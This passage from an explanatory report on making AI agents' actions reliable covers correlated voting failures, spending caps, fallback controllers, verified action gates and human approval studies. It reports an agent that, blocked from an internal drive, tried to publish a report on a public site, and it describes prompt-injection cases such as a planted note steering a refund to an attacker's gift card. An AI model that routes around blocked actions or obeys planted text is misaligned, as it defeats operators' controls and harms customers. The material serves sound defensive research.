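Both groups found that programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron and colleagues counted 429 inputs on which two or more programs failed, when they expected 115. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that a vote of three achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and a vote of five achieved 44%. A vote of three programs from the same model achieved only 27%. Changing the prompt made little difference.

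The two groups reached different conclusions largely because they chose different comparisons. Ron and colleagues compared votes with the average program. Voting also beat the average model in the study by Nogueira and colleagues, but they compared votes with the best single model as well. Their most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97 when voting, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. In the missile experiment, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so no vote could have beaten them either.

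The tasks and scoring also favoured voting more in the missile experiment than on the contest problems. In the missile experiment, one bad program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of all failures by individual programs, and two good programs can outvote it. For the contest problems, the researchers removed those that nearly every program solved. They also counted a vote as a failure if it got even one test wrong, so correcting nine of ten errors on a problem did not improve the score.

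Most of the failures that remained after voting came from a shared fault. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three in the missile experiment, 68% made no errors. The others failed on about 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that nearly all of them had the same flaw. The most common flaw was a mistake in geometry. Many programs needed the smallest circle that contains three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

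Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs and found a similar pattern. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, but most had the same underlying error. Programs can therefore look more independent in tests than they are. Failures were less correlated among stronger models, apparently because these models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared, such as choosing an algorithm that was too slow. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, who measured whether two wrong answers were the same, not whether the models failed on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, so their figures may not hold for the best current ones.

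An operator who knows which model is best may gain little by adding weaker ones to a vote. But when failures are very rare, no practical amount of testing can identify the best model. Voting then has the more modest use of protecting against the choice of an unusually bad one.

### A million steps without an error

The strongest result in favour of voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used a single small model to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and any wrong move would have spoiled the result.

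The system sent GPT-4.1-mini a separate request for each move. Each request contained the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to reply with the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then included the new position in the next request.

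If the model is right with probability p and all its errors are the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, then a required lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Meyerson and colleagues measured an error rate on the order of one in 1,000 for ordinary replies. At exactly that rate, the formula gives the following results for the full puzzle:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of an error at each step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
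|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The system made no errors, using at least three replies per step, or more than 3.1 million in total. For a fixed chance of success, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of replies grows in proportion to s ln s. At this error rate, a lead of four would be enough for a task a thousand times longer.

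Even here, errors were not fully independent. The first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Many of these wrong replies were very long or badly formatted, signs that the model had become confused, so the researchers discarded such replies instead of trying to repair them. This removed some of the repeated errors but not all. One step needed 18 votes because the model often read a list of disks from the wrong end and took disk 14, not disk 2, to be on top. When it made this mistake, the model wrote the resulting position in different ways, which split the votes for the wrong answer and may have helped the right answer win.

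The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. Each step has one correct answer that a program can compare exactly, the researchers supplied the strategy, and no move takes effect until the vote is over. The researchers accept that a simple program could solve the puzzle, and they leave open how many real tasks people can divide into such small steps. An invoice agent could vote on the account number before paying, but a vote after the transfer could not reverse it.

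### Random errors disappear and shared ones remain

The voting formula works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. Otherwise voting makes the result worse. Recall that q(x) is the chance that a system fails on input x. With one model, a required lead of three and a single possible wrong answer, voting changes that chance as follows:

| Chance of failure on one run, q(x) | Chance of failure after voting |
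|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
| 10% | 0.14% |
| 40% | 23% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 100% | 100% |

As the required lead grows, q(x) falls towards zero for inputs where it was below 50% and rises towards one for inputs where it was above. The failure probability therefore approaches the share of inputs on which the model is wrong more often than right, and more votes cannot reduce that share. For a vote among many different models, the limit is the share of inputs on which the most popular answer is wrong.

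Suppose half of the invoice agent's five serious failures per million payments are random and half come from invoices that show two account numbers. Voting among samples from the same model could remove almost all the random failures but would leave the other 2.5 per million, so the chance of at least one large loss in a million payments would fall only from 99.3% to 92%. A different model might read the two account numbers correctly, but the operator can't assume so without testing it on such invoices. A simple, verified program that compares the account number with an approved list is a more promising second check because it works in a different way.

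## How can system design limit the harm of a wrong action?

Checking each account number against an approved list can stop wrong payments without making the model more accurate. An operator can also limit the loss from any wrong payment that gets through. In the earlier formula for expected harm, n × p × s, better models and voting lower the failure probability p, while design limits lower s, the average loss per failure. These limits suit rare failures because an operator can often know the largest possible loss even when p is too small to measure.

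### Caps on amount and rate

Suppose the invoice agent makes 900 payments a day, averaging $2,000 each, and the payment software refuses any payment above $50,000. This doesn't limit a day's losses, because the agent could send any number of payments just under the cap. The operator therefore adds a daily cap on the total. If staff need T days to notice a problem, then whatever the model does,

total loss ≤ T × daily cap.

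| Limits in force | Most that wrong payments can lose in a day |
|---|---|
| $50,000 per payment | No limit ($45 million at 900 payments) |
| Also $2.5 million a day in total | $2.5 million |
| Also $100,000 a day to accounts never paid before | $2.5 million, of which at most $100,000 goes to new accounts |

The total cap has to exceed the company's normal spending of $1.8 million a day, so it still allows a very large loss. The cap on new accounts can be much tighter because few genuine payments go to new accounts. Both caps must apply to the combined payments of all copies of the agent. In the earlier example, 1,000 copies with a shared flaw lost $50 million in a day despite a $50,000 cap on each payment. A shared daily cap would have limited the loss to $2.5 million.

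Caps also delay genuine payments. *SoK* (2026), a review of agents that handle money, says that tight limits obstruct legitimate work, while loose ones permit large unauthorised transactions.

Many small errors can stay under every cap. If the agent overpays each invoice by $40, the company loses $36,000 a day, or about $13 million a year. Staff will find the overpayments only if they compare payments with what the company owed, and T keeps growing until they do. The cap on new accounts also doesn't limit the agent's systematic error on invoices that show two account numbers, because the company has paid the old account before.

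A cap must also apply to the loss itself, because orders of the same size can risk very different amounts. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) studied AI agents that trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. In one example, an agent that sells one option and buys another as protection can lose at most $400. Without the protective option, it can lose $9,900 on an order of the same size. Of the 22 scored systems that could place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model, but only four calculated and enforced a maximum loss before trading.

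Software can block any payment that would exceed a cap, because the amount is known beforehand. The price of a call to a language model depends on how much text the model produces, so it is known only afterwards. A budget for such calls can therefore overrun by the cost of one call, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out. A cap set by one provider also can't limit an agent's total spending across several providers, according to *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets.

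### Delay, reversal and restricted permissions

A delay gives someone time to cancel a wrong payment. If checks during the delay catch a fraction r of wrong payments, expected harm falls by that fraction. Without checks, the delay only makes suppliers wait longer. The operator could hold only those invoices whose account details differ from those on the supplier's previous invoice, and have a clerk phone the supplier on a number already on file. This would catch the systematic error that the caps let through.

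Backups limit the harm of a wrong deletion because the data can be restored. They must be stored where the agent can't access them, or the same wrong action could delete them too.

When an agent's permissions are restricted, a wrong action can harm only what those permissions let it reach. *SoK* recommends permissions tied to one narrow task instead of standing access to a whole account. The main drawback is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating a coding agent's tools as safe but laborious, since someone must configure every new capability. People also tend to loosen such limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for system commands, and many of these permissions in effect allowed any command.

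In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that an agent can also stay within its permissions and still do more than its user asked. When agents are denied a request, they look for another route. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A separate automatic check stopped it. A restriction therefore has to cover every route to the same effect.

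### A trusted fallback controller

A machine that keeps moving still needs to be controlled after an action is blocked. The Simplex architecture, originally a way to test new controllers safely, pairs an untrusted controller with a simple backup. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems around neural networks, one that balanced a pole on a rotating arm and one that drove a small rover.

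The neural network normally controls the machine while a safety monitor tracks its state. For the pole, the engineers calculated in advance a set of angles and speeds from which the backup controller is certain to recover. The monitor must hand over control to the backup before the pole leaves this set. If the pole is inside the set and no command can move it outside before the next check, the backup will still be able to recover it then. The same reasoning applies at every later check, however bad the network's commands are. For the rover, whose hazards are harder to capture in equations, Nesti and colleagues instead suggest limits on speed and distance from obstacles.

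Engineers have to design the monitor separately for each machine, and switching repeatedly between controllers can itself make the machine unstable. The calculated set of safe states may also be much smaller than the true one, so the backup takes over when the network could have kept the machine safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reduce these unnecessary takeovers by choosing among several backup controllers according to current conditions.

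A gate that tests proposals one at a time becomes less reliable when the agent can retry. Suppose each unsafe proposal has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests err independently and the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes, it has a 40% chance of succeeding within 10 tries and a 92% chance within 50. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that the gate should instead fix the whole set of permitted actions before it receives any proposal. Retries then don't raise the probability of error, which is the chance that the set contains any unsafe action, although the error probabilities of successive decisions still add up. If there is also a certified fallback and no way to bypass the gate, the operator can replace the model without redoing the safety argument.

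Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on every gate with incomplete information. If two situations require different decisions, then

α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where α is the chance of permitting something unsafe, β is the chance of withholding something safe, and δ measures how well the gate's information distinguishes the two situations. If a forged change of bank details looks exactly like a genuine one, δ is zero. A gate that passes at most 1% of the forgeries must then hold back at least 99% of the genuine changes. A phone call to the supplier helps because it raises δ.

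### Shields for learned controllers

A shield is a gate that uses a model of the environment to calculate which actions are safe. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of their outcomes. A classical shield blocks any action that might eventually lead to a bad state. Within the model, this guarantees that the bad state never occurs, and the shield never interferes with a controller that is already safe. But the shield blocks most actions in environments where nearly all of them carry a tiny risk.

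*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) studies shields that tolerate some risk. A common design allows any action that is not much riskier than the safest one available, but these small increases can add up and push the total risk over the limit.

They also prove that no shield can always keep total risk within a limit and never interfere with a controller that already meets it. Suppose the limit is a 50% chance of a crash, and a robot arrives at one of two junctions with equal probability. Each junction has a safe road and a bad road that always ends in a crash. A controller that takes the bad road at only one junction crashes half the time, which the limit allows, but one that takes it at both always crashes. To prevent this, the shield must block at least one of the bad roads, so it also interferes with the controller that takes only that bad road,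 even though that controller meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues' own shields stay within the limit and become less restrictive as they process more records of past behaviour, but they may need a very large number of records. All these guarantees also depend on the model being correct. Building a model that is simple enough to compute with and still preserves the guarantee takes considerable expertise. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason few researchers use shields. Such a model would be even harder to build for an agent that deals with suppliers and fraudsters.

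### A monitor that may be perfect

The Sizewell B reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of code, with a target of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows what engineers can claim about the reliability of such a pair.

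Channel A is complex and fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability pfd_A. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails in a critical way however long it runs. The probability that it is imperfect is pnp_B. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, which is impossible if B is perfect. A system failure therefore requires that A fails on this demand and that B is imperfect.
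2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B's perfection is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every demand. Given the two probabilities, knowing whether B is perfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the probabilities multiply.

The result is

P(system fails) ≤ pfd_A × pnp_B.

With pfd_A = 10⁻³ and pnp_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵.

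Two failure rates can't be multiplied in the same way because separate channels tend to fail on the same hard demands, as the voting experiments showed. If two channels each fail on the same one demand in 1,000, they fail together at a rate of 10⁻³, not 10⁻⁶. The second step of Littlewood and Rushby's argument already allows for this overlap.

The bound averages over two possibilities, that B is perfect and that it is imperfect. With 99% probability the system never fails, and with 1% probability it may fail as often as A does alone. For the invoice agent, a gate with a 1% chance of being imperfect would cut the chance of any large loss in a million payments from 99.3% to at most 1%. This meets the target, which without the gate would require a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per payment.

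### How certain are the two numbers?

Nobody knows pfd_A or pnp_B exactly, and doubts about them can be linked. If A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that its designers misunderstood the requirements, and B's designers may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for common-cause failures, and the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × pfd_A × pnp_B.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which doubles the bound in their example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Even if the other two numbers fell to 10⁻⁴, making their product 10⁻⁸, the total would stay near 10⁻⁵ because of C. For the invoice agent, an outdated approved list would be a common cause of failure, since the agent and the gate would both accept a supplier's old account. Littlewood and Rushby also acknowledge that engineers had no experience of estimating a probability of imperfection.

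Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which allows B a failure probability of up to some tiny ε. The bound becomes

ε(1 − p_B) + pfd_A × p_B,

where p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. A reactor protection system that faces about 100 demands in its lifetime could use ε = 10⁻⁴, which keeps the chance of any failure to 1%. A payment gate that handles a million payments would need about 10⁻⁸.

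The extension makes test results more useful. A long run without failures adds confidence in quasi-perfection, but in the worst case it adds none in perfection, because it can't distinguish a perfect channel from one that almost never fails. In one of the paper's examples, with ε = 10⁻⁶, the upper bound on p_B falls from 10% to 2.5% after 100,000 tests without a failure, and to about one in a million after ten million tests.

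A small remaining doubt can still account for most of the estimated failure probability. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pfd_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that p_B is below 1%. Zhao and colleagues show that the average failure probability could still be as high as 5%, because the remaining 5% doubt allows for a system that always fails. If the assessor can also rule out a pfd_A above 10⁻³ and a p_B above 10%, the upper bound drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

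### Needless intervention

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. The rarity of A's failures gives no protection here, because the monitor alone causes the intervention. Littlewood and Rushby bound the combined risk per hour by

c₁(M₁ + F_A × P₁) + c₂(M₂ + F_B × P₂).

Here c₁ is the cost of a missed failure and c₂ the cost of a needless intervention. F_A is the main system's failure rate, and F_B is the rate of needless interventions if the monitor is prone to them. P₁ is the probability that the monitor can miss failures, and P₂ is the probability that it can intervene needlessly. M₁ and M₂ cover failures of shared parts such as sensors. A needless block on an invoice takes a few minutes of a clerk's time, so P₂ can be acceptable even if it is fairly high.

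In an aircraft, c₂ can be enormous. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the pilots were recovering from a series of stalls when a monitor treated the aircraft's rapid roll as faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the flight displays. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had assumed that no aircraft would roll at more than 40 degrees per second.

Suppressing false alarms can also suppress real ones. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped even though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The plane had an independent low-fuel warning, but the warning computer suppressed it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check a property close to the real hazard, such as how fuel is distributed among the tanks. For payments, that means checking that the account belongs to the supplier, not just that the account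 number has a valid format.

### Does human approval work?

Many agents pause before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. The person's decision depends partly on how confident the system appears. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their answers. When high confidence went with correct advice and low confidence with wrong advice, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When the labels were reversed, accuracy rose by only two points, and people often followed wrong advice labelled high-confidence.

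The simulated AI was right only half the time. An agent that is right 99.99% of the time would show high confidence on almost every action, so the reviewer would see nearly all its errors presented with high confidence, which is when people accept them most readily.

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In another experiment, with 2,784 people, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took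 extra work.

Reviewers catch fewer dangerous actions when approving requests becomes routine. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. If clerks did as well as the average tester, they would reduce the invoice agent's five serious failures per million payments to 4.3.

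An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 it missed, so people did worst on the commands where a second check would have been most useful. Anthropic sells the classifier as part of its product. The testers may also have been less careful because they were not protecting their own work, but ordinary users approve 97% of requests too.

Human reviewers may also miss wrong payments because such payments are so rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, a rate thousands of times higher than that of wrong payments, the students missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies an error that most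 voters make.

This may partly explain why people did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In that study, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. Those who set standing rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Of those in this group who were asked about small unrequested purchases, 61% accepted a $12 travel insurance policy and 61% accepted a $25 lounge pass.

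### When review still helps

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe, because each routine request uses up the reviewer's attention. Suppose a filter sends a clerk only a few invoices a day, including half of the wrong ones. At the rates in Anthropic's study, the clerk would catch about 17% of those, or 8.5% of all wrong invoices. A clerk who reviewed every invoice would catch about 5% of the wrong ones after the first 50 invoices. Both rates are low, but the filter also removes most of the clerk's work.

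The content of an approval request also matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its requests to run individual commands. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, but users may learn little about a command's effect from reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' actions on files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether the user could undo the action.

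An operator can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the real cases and keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from approval. Planted errors also make failures seem less rare. Workers on a medical labelling platform missed fewer real positive cases when Epping and colleagues raised the share of positive cases in their feedback.

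### Tasks with no safe default

Most of these measures assume that stopping is safe. A reactor can shut down and an invoice can wait a day, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and withholding an urgent prescription may harm the patient. In *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2009) note that a monitor turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which can itself be dangerous. When it is, something else must take over. They give the example of military aircraft whose primary system has a much more limited "get you home" backup.

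For such tasks, the system must keep its safe default available while it works. The Simplex monitor does this by keeping the pole where the backup controller can still stop it from falling. Checking each step for immediate danger may not be enough. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a vehicle can avoid every collision and still make its mission impossible, for example by using up its budget. An agent that prescribes urgent medicines would similarly need a doctor on call with enough time to take over, and the operator would have to pay for that doctor even on days when nothing goes wrong.

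Some tasks can be redesigned to have a safe stopping point. For example, an agent restructuring a database can work on a copy and switch to it only when the restructuring is finished, so an interruption leaves the original intact. If no such redesign or backup is possible, the outcome is dangerous whether a gate blocks the action or allows it, and safety again depends on how often the model is right.

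## What does a formally verified check on actions guarantee?

Where stopping is safe, a gate can stop the model's wrong actions, but only if the gate works. Formal verification can give part of the reason to think it does, by producing a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification in every case the proof covers. A gate is a good candidate for it because a gate is much smaller than a language model.

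*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate built in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to check mathematical proofs. The gate inspects each tool call, which is a request an agent sends to another program, such as a shop's refund system. The paper's policies for shops, airlines and phone companies contain 45 rules in 583 lines of code.

### One refund request, from proposal to verdict

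Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle to an online shop. While looking up the order, the agent reads a planted note which claims that the customer has approved a refund to a certain gift card. The card belongs to an attacker. The agent believes the note and proposes the refund, which LEANGUARD handles in six steps:

1. The gate intercepts the call and treats its contents as unproven. The agent cannot write rules, proofs or records of approval.
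2. A program called an adapter collects trusted evidence from the shop's database and from the gate's own log. This evidence shows that the customer has logged in, owns the order and has received the kettle. The planted note does not count, because text returned by a tool is never evidence.
3. The gate looks for a permit, a rule that places the call in an authorised class, and would refuse the call without one. The shop's agent has a permit to use the refund tool.
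4. The gate checks every requirement. Among other things, the customer must have confirmed this exact refund, and the money must go to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's account. Both of these checks fail.
5. The gate checks for prohibitions, which block a call whatever else is true. The retail policy has none, but a policy could, for instance, prohibit erasing audit logs.
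6. The gate refuses the call. It can also tell the agent which rules failed and suggest asking the customer.

The customer then uses a trusted screen to confirm a refund to the original card. The confirmation works once, for that refund only, and lapses if the relevant records change. The gate allows the new call and logs it before the refund tool runs. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the refund went through, the log entry prevents an automatic second attempt.

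Missing evidence also leads to a refusal. Suppose a rule requires that the shop has not already refunded the order, but the database entry is blank. A careless program might read the blank as "not refunded" and pay twice, whereas LEANGUARD treats it as an error. The complete decision rule is

allow = (some permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check ends in an error).

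### What the theorem covers

Sankar and colleagues express each policy both as the program that makes the decisions and as a formula in temporal logic, which can represent statements about sequences of events, such as "the customer confirmed this before the refund". They prove that the program and the formula agree for every possible history, so any call that the gate allows satisfies the formula. Lean checks the proofs when the operator builds the policy, so checking them adds no delay to individual calls.

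Unlike a statistical bound, the theorem contains no failure probability. It holds however often the model is wrong and however much the incoming requests change. But it assumes that the evidence matches reality and that every consequential call goes through the gate. The formal policy must also express what the operator wants, which Lean cannot check. In Littlewood and Rushby's bound for two-channel systems, a proof therefore reduces the probability that the gate is imperfect, but doubts about these three conditions remain.

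### Results, and the gap between formal and intended policy

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench, which has 278 customer-service tasks, and DTap, which mixes ordinary tasks with attacks. The attacks are either in the user's request (direct) or hidden in data the agent reads (indirect).

| Measure | No gate | Gate, bare refusal | Gate with feedback |
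|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls carried out | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench: episodes a judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| DTap: successful direct attacks | 57.9% | – | 5.9% |
| DTap: successful indirect attacks | 22.3% | – | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | – | 12.5% |

The zero counts follow from the theorem, provided that every call passes through the gate. The researchers found 33 forbidden calls in 28 of the 1,390 unguarded episodes. This count is a minimum because they could not tell from the recordings whether customers had given consent.

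The share of tasks completed fell by 3.8 percentage points when the check refused actions without giving a reason. Telling the agent which rule it had broken recovered about half of that loss, and chance could explain the rest. With this feedback, success fell only in retail, by 7.9 points. Two rules in the formal policy were stricter than the written policy, and one of them stopped 158 retail calls, which may explain part of the loss.

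The judge was a language model that compared each episode with the full written policy. If the formal policy had captured every written rule, the evidence had been correct and the judge had made no mistakes, the judge would have flagged nothing once the gate was in place. With feedback, it flagged 97 calls, all of which the gate had allowed. The formal policy had a rule for the matters at issue in 60 of them. The judge was often wrong about these 60 because it didn't have the gate's evidence, such as a record that a customer's phone was abroad. But some of the flags identified real errors. A separate model stood in for the trusted confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, in one type of case by losing the customer's payment limit.

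Another 34 flagged calls involved behaviour that the formal policy had no rule for, such as transferring a customer to a human too early. The remaining 5.6% or 6.5% of flagged episodes therefore does not directly measure how much the formal policy leaves out.

The DTap results show the opposite mismatch, a formal policy that is too strict. The policy let agents read records but not change anything, although many ordinary tasks required a booking, a trade or an email. About half of the tasks that failed only with the gate in place were medical ones, where the gate blocked patient registration. Excluding medical tasks, completion fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75% while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The low attack rates in other areas are partly the result of a gate that also blocked most useful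 work.

The gate allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false bill amount, a request for card details or a manipulated diagnosis, and a gate on tool calls can't protect a person who acts on a false statement.

Lean can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. Sankar and colleagues tried this afterwards on 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call. For 88 of them, the software found a change and proved that the policy allowed it, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 cases, it redirected a refund to the original payment method. Such a proof does not show that the customer wants the new call.

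### Which policies can a gate enforce?

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) asks which policies a gate could enforce if it must decide before an irreversible action takes effect. Ray requires the gate to be sound, meaning that the actions it allows never break the policy, and transparent, meaning that it never interferes with a sequence of actions that complies. Without the transparency requirement, a gate that blocked every action would qualify.

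Ray proves that only safety properties meet both conditions. In a safety property, every violation becomes certain after a finite number of actions. If P is the set of acceptable endless histories, then for every history x outside P there is some n such that

no continuation of the first n actions of x is in P.

A daily cap on transfers to each recipient is a safety property. The gate can enforce it by blocking any transfer that would exceed the cap. The rule "Send nothing after the user withdraws permission" is also a safety property.

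"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, because no finite history is enough to establish a violation. Even if no confirmation has arrived after a year, one could still arrive later. The gate must therefore allow a proposed payment, since the history could still comply, and it can't take the payment back later. Software that held the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but it would be useless if the supplier confirms only after receiving the money.

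The invoice operator could instead require that the agent make no second payment to a supplier until the supplier has confirmed the first. This safety property limits unconfirmed payments to one per supplier. A gate can't make the agent issue an urgent prescription, however, even though it can block a wrong one. A deadline would make a missed prescription visible, but the gate would still have no action to block.

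Powerful policy languages also make mistakes harder to find. Ray shows that if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can always determine whether a policy would ever block anything. A program can determine this under suitable restrictions, including that counters only go up. Counters that only go up are enough for spending caps and quotas.

### When a rule depends on a fallible judge

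Some rules depend on facts that aren't recorded in any database. To enforce "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient", a gate can look up the recipient in a list, but it needs a judge, usually a language model, to decide whether the text contains personal data. A proof can show that the gate handles the judge's answer correctly, but not that the answer is right.

Suppose a judge rates emails as high, medium or low risk. It rates 90% of the emails with personal data as high, 9% as medium and 1% as low. It rates 2% of the harmless emails as high, 18% as medium and 80% as low.

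| What the gate blocks | Emails with personal data that it misses | Harmless emails that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings | 10% | 2% |
| High and medium ratings | 1% | 20% |
| Everything | 0% | 100% |

The limit that Wan and colleagues proved for gates with incomplete information already implies this kind of trade-off, and Ray makes it exact using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic statistical result. For any given information and permitted miss rate, there is a minimum rate of false blocks that no rule or combination of judges using the same information can go below. In the example, a gate that blocks high and medium ratings would still let through about 100 of every 10,000 emails with personal data, and a more rigorous proof about the gate could not reduce that number.

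An operator can set the threshold by conformal calibration, but the guarantee is then only statistical. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. When Ray limited the miss rate to 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything, because each calibration set had only 17 or 18 violations, too few for any limit below about 5.3%. At a limit of 10%, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

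Attackers can also write text that misleads the judge. When Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the attackers' instructions, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

Exact rules have the same weakness if their evidence comes from text that an attacker can change. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded agent runs through a program that checks temporal rules. One rule checked where the agent had found a payee. A single planted line made a simple version of this rule miss 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the payee to the specific lookup that supplied it stopped this attack.

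Kekatos and colleagues also tried general rules that required earlier approval for risky actions. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky type of action. They flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. On a second collection, a formally verified monitor flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks as two unverified ones, so verification did not make up for the earlier events missing from the recordings.

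Recordings also can't show how an agent will respond to a refusal, so Ray reran an agent through 949 attack episodes with a gate that blocked 78% of its calls. The attack success rate fell from 4.7% to 0.4%, and the task completion rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it.

### VeriGuard, FORGE and NOMOS

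Other gates described as formal or verified offer different guarantees. In VeriGuard, a language model turns a request such as "never email addresses outside the company" into a small Python program and a list of conditions the program must meet. Testing and a program verifier then check the code before deployment. The verifier proves that

{conditions on the inputs} program {conditions on the result},

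which means that whenever the inputs meet the first conditions, the result meets the second. At run time, however, another language model reads the agent's output and fills in the program's inputs. If it reads a payment of $20,000 as $2,000, the verified program will correctly apply the rule to the wrong amount.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) reduced attack success to zero for all four models tested on one security benchmark. Attack success had already reached zero before the verification step was added, so we can infer little from this result about the value of the proof. A guardrail that asked a language model whether each action was allowed also stopped every attack, although agents usually completed fewer tasks with it. On a benchmark of rules for web browsing, VeriGuard's decisions were only 95% to 97% accurate despite the proofs. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge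 that a person still has to check that the generated conditions express what the user meant.

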